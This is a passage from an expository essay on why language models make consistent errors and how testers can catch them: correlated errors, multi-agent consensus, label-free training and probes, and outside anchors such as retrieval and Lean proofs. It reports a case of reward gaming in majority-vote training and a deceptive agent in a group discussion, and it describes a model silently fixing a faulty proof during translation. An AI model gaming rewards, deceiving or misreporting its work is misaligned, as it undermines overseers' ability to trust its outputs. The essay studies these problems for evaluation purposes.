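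The 60% and the 9.6% have different denominators, so one pair of models can produce both figures. Suppose model A makes 100 consistent errors and model B answers 80 of those questions correctly. B gets the other 20 wrong and gives A's wrong answer on 12 of them. On 10 of those 12, it gives that answer in every sample. The overlap in consistent errors is then 10 out of 100, or 10%, while agreement when both are wrong is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

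When a tester uses B to check A's answers, the most useful number is how many of A's errors B repeats, which is 12 out of 100. That number depends on how often B is wrong when A is wrong, which Kim, Garg and colleagues deliberately left out of their measure. The 9.6% may also be lower than the overlap between equally capable models, because a 70-billion-parameter model correctly answers many questions that a 14-billion-parameter model gets wrong.

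Goel and colleagues use a different measure, CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent. If both are right 70% of the time on questions with ten options, independent models would agree on a right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one about 1%, or 50% in total. If they actually agree 65% of the time, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.3. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their final choices.

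| Measure | Questions it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in consistent errors | Those on which one model is consistently wrong | The other model consistently makes the same error |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Those that both models get wrong | Both choose the same wrong option |
| CAPA | All questions | Agreement on any option, beyond what independence would produce |

CAPA can be high even when models never share a wrong answer. In the example, two models that always chose different wrong options would still have a CAPA of 0.4 if they were right on the same 70% of questions.

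### Whether errors converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for models that shared a developer or a similar design. Their regression for HELM implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that this rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same calculation gives a rise from 40% to 45%.

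Newer models also seem to err on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Smaller open-weight models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as among Gemini models. The cause is unclear. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the open-weight models made almost no difference, and training small models on preferences didn't reproduce the effect.

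As a rough estimate, when one frontier judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, given an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60). The second judge therefore catches about two in five of the first judge's errors.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and open-weight judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. An open-weight judge therefore misses only about 45% of a frontier judge's errors, but it also rejects about a third of the right decisions, compared with about 4% for a second frontier judge. These differences nearly cancel out in the odds form of the residual error rate from earlier, so accepting only the decisions on which both judges agree lowers the error rate from 8% to a little over 5% with either kind of second judge.

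In one smaller comparison, however, the two best models were the least alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models that deviated strongly had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest. But these are only two models, and their low correlation on these tasks doesn't outweigh the high correlations in the much larger leaderboard data.

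Other high correlations between models' errors overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters. A forecast's error is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so if three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even though none made a mistake. The comparison with people is more informative than the 0.77 alone, but the human range comes from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

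Asking a different model is still usually better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' errors on four sets of estimation problems. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, so choosing checkers from different developers may help less than expected. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the overlap, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged as possibly mislabelled barely changed the shared errors.

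### Questions that every model gets wrong

Adding more models helps only if at least one of them is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) wrong, so neither voting among them nor sending each question to the best one can get more than 94.8% of that set right. Because the set is small, the true share of questions that all the models miss could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the 17.

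The usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, can't show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from none of the questions to a quarter of them. In Chen's data, a statistical model built from all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the language models would fail together on 2.3% of the questions, less than half the actual rate.

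Still, models that are all wrong can disagree, and a tester who compares their answers will then notice a problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of about 12,000 that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. The actual share varied widely between 23% and 100%. Some questions split the models, but on others all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and comparing the models would never expose those errors.

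Disagreement among models can also reveal errors when a majority vote doesn't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A tester who checked every question on which the models disagreed would therefore find nearly all of the errors. But the models will also disagree on many questions that the best one answers correctly, so the tester could have to check a large part of the test by hand.

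### Models that see each other's answers

All these comparisons assume that each model answers separately. In many systems, several models work as agents that read and build on each other's output, so agreement between them can spread an error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can reach a false consensus. They may make the same error from the start because they share a base model or similar training. Or they may begin with different answers and move towards the apparent majority view, which makes that view look even better supported to the next agent.

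*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measured how errors changed when six agents exchanged answers over five rounds on 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Errors increased during the exchange, with an amplification factor of 1.34. The factor was 1.45 in networks where a few agents had many connections, since an error that reached one of those agents could spread to many others. A defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and sometimes isolated them reduced the factor from 1.34 to 1.08. Because the defence used outside evidence, the improvement doesn't show that the agents could have corrected themselves.

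An error can also persist after its source is gone. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents each held part of the evidence and had to work out a fact together. Honest agents kept passing on the one deceptive agent's false evidence after that agent had left the discussion. Adding observers who had no evidence of their own made the group less likely to settle on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than correct. The paper recommends recording where each claim came from, so that five agents who repeat one report don't count as five sources.

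A tester can keep models from influencing one another's answers by collecting every answer before any model sees another's, but this does not prevent errors the models share from training.

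## Training a model to be consistent without labels

The checks described so far leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train for consistency, either by rewarding a model when its answers agree or by fitting a probe whose outputs follow rules of logic. Neither method needs labels, but a model rewarded for agreement gets the same reward whether its answers are true or false. Training can therefore turn a model's inconsistent errors into consistent ones.

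### When agreement becomes the reward

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gives its favourite answer to each in 70% of samples. The favourite is right on 800 questions and wrong on 200, so a single answer is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If a tester samples ten answers to each question, about 97% of the questions will get both a yes and a no. A developer then trains the model to give its favourite answer every time. Accuracy rises to 80%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer to the other 200 questions in every sample, so resampling will never reveal those errors.

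In one common form of this training, the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the majority can be wrong. The samples may happen to favour an answer that isn't the model's most probable one, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. If a model answers a yes/no question wrongly 70% of the time, the majority of 11 samples is wrong 92% of the time, and the majority of 33 about 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to tell that the most probable answer is wrong without outside evidence, since a wrong answer can have as large a majority as a right one.

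The error can also reinforce itself, because rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more frequent in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose right answer is 1. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a milder case on competition maths, where agreement rose much faster than in training with the right answers, but accuracy did not improve.

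Majority-vote training often works, though, and my 1,000-question example is too pessimistic in treating each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same maths problems, once rewarding right answers and once rewarding majority answers. The majority of 64 samples was right on 74.7% of 500 other problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training with right answers. Among the hardest of these problems, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66, and majority-vote training corrected 13 of them.

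The corrections are possible because each training step adds up the effects of hundreds of questions. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong rewards that push in different directions mostly cancel out, as long as the right ones push in a common direction. To test this, they reversed 20% of the rewards. When they chose these at random, the expected update still pointed the same way as with correct rewards (a cosine of about 1). When they chose them by a shared rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. In his experiments, Krestnikov found a similar contrast between scattered errors and errors that follow one false rule. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority-vote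 training to do worst on errors that recur across many questions, such as widely shared misconceptions.

### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach looks for truth in the model's activations without changing its weights. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the idea that a model's activations may distinguish true statements from false ones even when the model repeats a popular misconception. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to pass a negation check without labels.

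1. Turn each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻.

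For each question, the probe's loss is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

The loss does not distinguish a probe from its mirror image, which replaces every *p* with 1 − *p*. The sum in the first term becomes (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1, which is the original with its sign changed, so its square is the same. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, the mirror image swaps them, so the smaller of the two also stays the same.

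Take two questions, "Are cats mammals?" (yes) and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" (no). The table gives the loss for several possible probes.

| Probe | Cats: p⁺, p⁻ | Sum: p⁺, p⁻ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Wrong on both | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Yes to both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| No to both | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
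| Accepts every statement | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.45 |

The loss rules out only the last two. Step 3 also rules out "yes to both" and "no to both", because the subtraction makes a linear probe's average score, before its conversion to a probability, the same for the "Yes" statements as for the "No" statements. The right answers and their reverse both remain. The probe that is wrong on both questions could also perfectly detect something else, such as whether a question is about arithmetic.

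Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two directions gave the higher accuracy. They note that conjunctions could in principle settle the direction without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always gives a false statement, so the group containing these conjunctions must be the false one. This relies on the tester's knowledge of what "and" means. But if the probe has found what most people believe instead of what is true, conjunctions will settle the direction just as well, and the answers will still be wrong wherever most people are wrong.

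Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

A simpler method that ignored the consistency rule did nearly as well, at 70.1%. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which the differences between each question's two activations vary most. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the activations, meaning one that stands out strongly enough to find without labels. The result also suggests that the original method succeeded mostly because of this salience, and that the consistency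 rule contributed very little.

### The proof and the planted distractors

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without identifying truth, by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter *k*. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too.

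A second proof covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* on a single question leaves the loss unchanged, so doing this on a chosen set of questions can turn a trained probe's answers into any other pattern with the same loss. As in the earlier counting argument, *n* questions have 2ⁿ equally good patterns. The proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original slightly favours low probabilities when p⁺ and p⁻ don't add up to 1.

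These results show that such probes exist, but a linear probe can't produce every pattern from a real model's activations. To see which pattern the training would find, Farquhar and colleagues planted distractors in the prompts. Their main tests used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

In one test, half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the others with "Shed". The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting values. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the model's activations did contain the information about the reviews.

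In another test, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have learned only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the statement. With a model trained to follow instructions, mentioning her opinion once did not mislead the methods, but repeating it several times did.

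The next experiment avoids that problem because the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the test question. Alice correctly classifies texts by topic, except that she refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on the other texts. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

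A probe like that would be hard to notice in testing, since its answers follow a rule and most of them are right. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and superstitious people, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Internal coherence maximization

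Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a much stronger requirement than negation. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples as true or false and looks for labels that a base model can predict from one another. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to this one's label. The mutual-predictability score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

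Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

The overall score multiplies this sum by a constant and subtracts the number of logical contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The method can't try every set of labels, so it starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and searches from there. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score a little, but less often as the search goes on.

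Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and for simplicity each label in a row has the same one.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradiction? |
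|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.2 | Yes |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.4 | No |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.4 | No |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.8 | No |

Labelling everything true is very predictable, so the logical rule is there to exclude it. The last row breaks no rule but doesn't correspond to any concept the model knows. The second and third rows are mirror images, which CCS couldn't have told apart. Here the model's knowledge of the word "harmless" makes the honest pattern more probable, so a preference learned from its training text serves as the anchor.

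The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues reran the experiments on copies of the data without labels, to make sure the right answers hadn't leaked in. The table gives accuracy on new examples after training Llama models on different labels, with the best CCS probe for comparison.

| Task | Benchmark labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
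| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM did better than the crowdworkers who labelled the Alpaca data. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, while five human annotators averaged 60%. The researchers then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using rewards from a model trained on ICM labels. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

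On TruthfulQA, coherence clearly favoured the true answers. The base model had presumably learned the corrections along with the myths, and "this claim is true" is a more familiar concept than "this claim is a common mistake". But the 90.9% probably overstates how well the method works. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the logical rule for this benchmark depends on the answer key, because it requires answers to the same question to share a label if they have the same true label. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, the benchmark lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers, so the rule forces one label on all four. If the model confidently labels one of them wrong, the rule gives the other three the correct label as well.

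This leak can't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that dropping the rule lowered TruthfulQA scores only moderately. Wording may explain some of the rest. Namjoo and colleagues found that it often reveals the right answer in a related version of the benchmark. A pattern like "sounds like a careful correction" would be highly coherent and score well there.

ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A few labels are enough to spot this failure, but without them the output would look like any other coherent judgement of poetry.

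The search may also be unreliable. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run had finished. A developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop. A simpler method repeatedly uses the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and repairs contradictions along the way. It needed much less compute and closed at least 83% of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with benchmark labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, though, real labels raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained far less because, unlike training on labels, they can only draw out what the model has already learned.

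### Salient but wrong patterns

Shrivastava and colleagues warned that such methods may fail where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the more general problem of salient features unrelated to truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random.

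How much this lowered accuracy depended on the feature. When the prompt had a character agree with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A character's opinion probably stands out more to a language model than the tense of a verb.

The researchers also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the predictions of nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, except for a group of methods that combined many PCA directions. Similarly, for online comments, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.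 Repeatedly prompting the model with its own predictions avoided this.

The repeated-prompting method was a substitute for ICM, which took too much compute to run. The two methods' labels had been about equally accurate in earlier tests, but the methods differ, and truth might be more salient to a larger model than to an 8-billion-parameter one. The distractors in the maths problems were also artificial. Political leaning is a more realistic test because nobody added it deliberately.

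Attempts to fix the methods have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into groups and normalises each group separately, so that a distracting feature stands out less. Canavan and colleagues tried this in a smaller experiment and didn't think it changed their conclusions. They also combined the unsupervised loss with labels from the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, which helped only some of the time.

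### What decides which pattern wins

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both the successes and the failures. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours, so the most coherent labels are the set with the highest joint probability. Choosing them is a sensible default when there is little other evidence, because a pretrained model has learned from more text than any other source of guesses. But this favours true answers only to the extent that the model already assigns them high probability.

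The text around a question can change what the model expects. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of assigned personas, such as people from particular countries. On a set of survey questions, prompts with ICM labels reached 71.7% accuracy and prompts with real labels reached 71.2%. This is useful for representing a range of opinions, but it also supports Farquhar and colleagues' prediction about simulated beliefs, because ICM finds true answers on TruthfulQA but finds a persona's answers when the prompt sets one up.

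The outcome depends on whether the truth is the most coherent and salient pattern available to the model for the questions at hand. For school maths it usually is, because there are many different ways to get a problem wrong. For famous myths it probably is too, at least in a large model trained on the corrections. It clearly wasn't for the Exponential Time Hypothesis before October 2026. If a developer had asked a base model in 2024 to label statements about the hypothesis and its consequences, labelling them all true would have been logically consistent, and each label would have made the others more predictable. The correct labels were just as consistent, but hardly anyone had written text that assumed them. Training the model on the all-true labels would have made it more confident in a false belief.

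A few labelled questions can fix the mirror-image problem, but separating truth from popular opinion takes questions on which the two disagree. A hundred labelled questions that most people answer correctly fit truth and popular opinion equally well, however carefully the labels are checked.

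## Checking against evidence from outside the model

Labels that separate truth from popular opinion have to come from outside the model. They are one kind of anchor, like the known value f(1) = 2 that showed that the program computing 3x was wrong. An anchor can reveal errors that comparing the model's own answers can't, as long as it doesn't contain the same error.

### What counts as an anchor

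A fact is an anchor for a model's answer if a wrong answer would conflict with it and if somebody established it without relying on the model's answers or on the claims that misled the model.

The second condition depends on how people found out the fact, whether or not the model has read about it. A study that examined the hands of knuckle crackers is an anchor even if the training text includes it, because the result came from looking at hands. A magazine article published after the model's training ended is still not an anchor if it only repeats the claim that the habit causes arthritis.

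An outside source's independence from the model matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a tester keeps only the answers confirmed by a reference work that is wrong on 2% of the questions. If the reference work's errors are unrelated to the model's, at most about 0.2% of the confirmed answers are wrong. If the model also makes every error in the reference work, about 2.2% are wrong.

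| Candidate anchor | What it can settle | How it could share the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | Almost any question, roughly | It learned from much the same text |
| A retrieved page | Anything that somebody has written about | Its writer may have repeated the myth, or written before the fact changed |
| A specialist's judgement | Questions in the specialist's field | The specialist may have learned from the same textbooks |
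| An outcome, such as an event or a program's output | Claims that something observable depends on | Somebody has to decide what the outcome should have been |
| A formal proof | Mathematics and precisely specified software | A model may have translated the claim wrongly |

### Retrieved documents

In retrieval, software searches the web or a document collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. This suits facts that have changed since the model was trained, because pages can be updated. If a company's website names the new chief executive, a model that reads it can answer correctly even if most of its training text names the old one.

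But search software mainly looks for pages that match the question, and an old or mistaken page can match as well as a good one. For example, someone who asks in December 2026 whether anyone has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis should find the refutation easily, but someone who asks only whether Cluster Editing has a subexponential algorithm may find the older paper showing that none exists if the hypothesis is true. A question worded like a myth may also bring up pages that repeat the myth.

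A real source can also have been retracted. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. To see the retraction, a user would have had to open the cited paper, not just check that it existed.

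Ganesh and colleagues measured how retrieval affects consistent errors. They gave models questions from Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, two sets built from Wikipedia, along with Wikipedia passages that a standard word-matching program had found. They then reworded each question automatically and sorted the results into stable right answers, stable wrong answers and answers that changed with the wording.

Retrieval moved many questions into the first group, so the models made fewer errors overall. But many questions that had produced a stable wrong answer now produced a changing one, while a smaller number went the other way. To find out why, the researchers counted the questions whose different wordings retrieved different documents. These were much more common among the questions with changing answers.

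Ganesh and colleagues treat the extra instability as a drawback of retrieval, which it is for ordinary users, but it partly helps testers because a rewording check can catch an error that changes with the wording. The smaller group, whose answers became consistently wrong, is more worrying because the same check can no longer catch those errors. The experiment probably makes retrieval look more reliable than it is, because the questions and the documents both came from Wikipedia. On the open web, the retrieved passages will sometimes support the wrong answer.

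### Models that keep their own answer

Retrieving the right document doesn't help if the model ignores it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to retrieved text when their confidence is low. Many consistent errors are confident answers about familiar subjects, so the model may keep its wrong answer even when the retrieved text contradicts it. The paper adds that small changes to the passages or their order can switch a model from one source to the other.

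How often models keep a memorised answer depends on the evidence against it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages supporting a different answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorised answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases. These experiments date from 2021 to 2024, so the percentages describe older models.

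A newer result in the same comparison points to the opposite danger. On tasks that required the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A model whose right answers change this easily will correct outdated facts when given an accurate document, but it will also pick up new errors from an inaccurate one.

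Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed, perhaps because the prompts differed. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory, but their prompts contained only a false statement with nothing to support it. *MillStone* (2025) summarises experiments with 533,000 claims and supporting passages, in which larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones from the same family. Models in these experiments also preferred evidence that agreed with what they had already learned, so mixed search results could leave a false belief in place.

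For current models, the quality of the document is probably a bigger problem than the model keeping its own answer despite the document. The best model in the test of changed medical guidelines recognised nearly every change when it had the new text, though it didn't always apply the change fully. A tester can look for errors by asking each question with and without the documents. If the answers differ, somebody should read the source. If they agree, the document may have confirmed the answer or the model may have ignored it, and the only way to tell is to read the source.

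### Outcomes

Forecasts are a good test because an event that happens after a model's training ends can't have been in its training text, and no popular belief can change how it turned out. But one forecast proves little, because even a reasonable one can be wrong.

With many forecasts, a tester can check whether the probabilities are right on average. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, and only 50 happen. If the forecasts were good, the count would usually be within about nine of 70, so 50 is strong evidence of error. With only ten forecasts, five events happening instead of seven could easily be luck. Related events also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, since a single recession could settle dozens of economic forecasts at once. A model that is too optimistic about everything could fail this test while satisfying every rule linking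 one probability to another, such as the rule that a team can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage.

Running a program shows what it does, but a tester also has to know what it should do. If the model that wrote the 3x program also writes the tests, one test may give 12 as the correct answer for double 4, and the program will pass. That result shows only that the model's program and test are consistent with each other. The test provides outside evidence when the expected answer comes from somewhere else, such as adding 4 and 4.

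Experiments can test claims about the physical world in the same way, but they take more work. To test whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, researchers would have to follow people for years and allow for other differences between those who do it and those who don't. And some beliefs could be false without any observable consequences. Running programs could never expose an error in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example.

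### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof did expose the error. In a formal language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out a statement, its definitions and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, a few standard axioms and earlier results. The kernel doesn't rely on textbooks or expert opinion, so it can accept a refutation of a claim that both had treated as probable.

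Lean can establish that a formal statement has a valid proof, but not what the statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

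People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

The risk grows with the number of definitions behind the statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a new theorem about the zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition, which leaves little room for error. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the library. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI.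 Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that they were right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and unprovable. But this is still a consistency check, and it is weaker evidence against definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

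On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three manuscripts could agree with one another because they shared the mistake.

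According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence that proof checking catches such errors. All three withdrawals came from one error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed among the manuscripts without code.

Xena also found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that people had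 still not tested this systematically, but saw no reason to expect failures.

Even when the statement is right, the proof in the paper may differ from the one the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to turn that proof into Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. A reader who knew only that the Lean version compiled might have thought the original proof was sound.

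Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. The final theorem is still proved, but anyone who uses the paper's version of the lemma in other work is relying on a statement that Lean hasn't checked. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

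### When the checker itself is wrong

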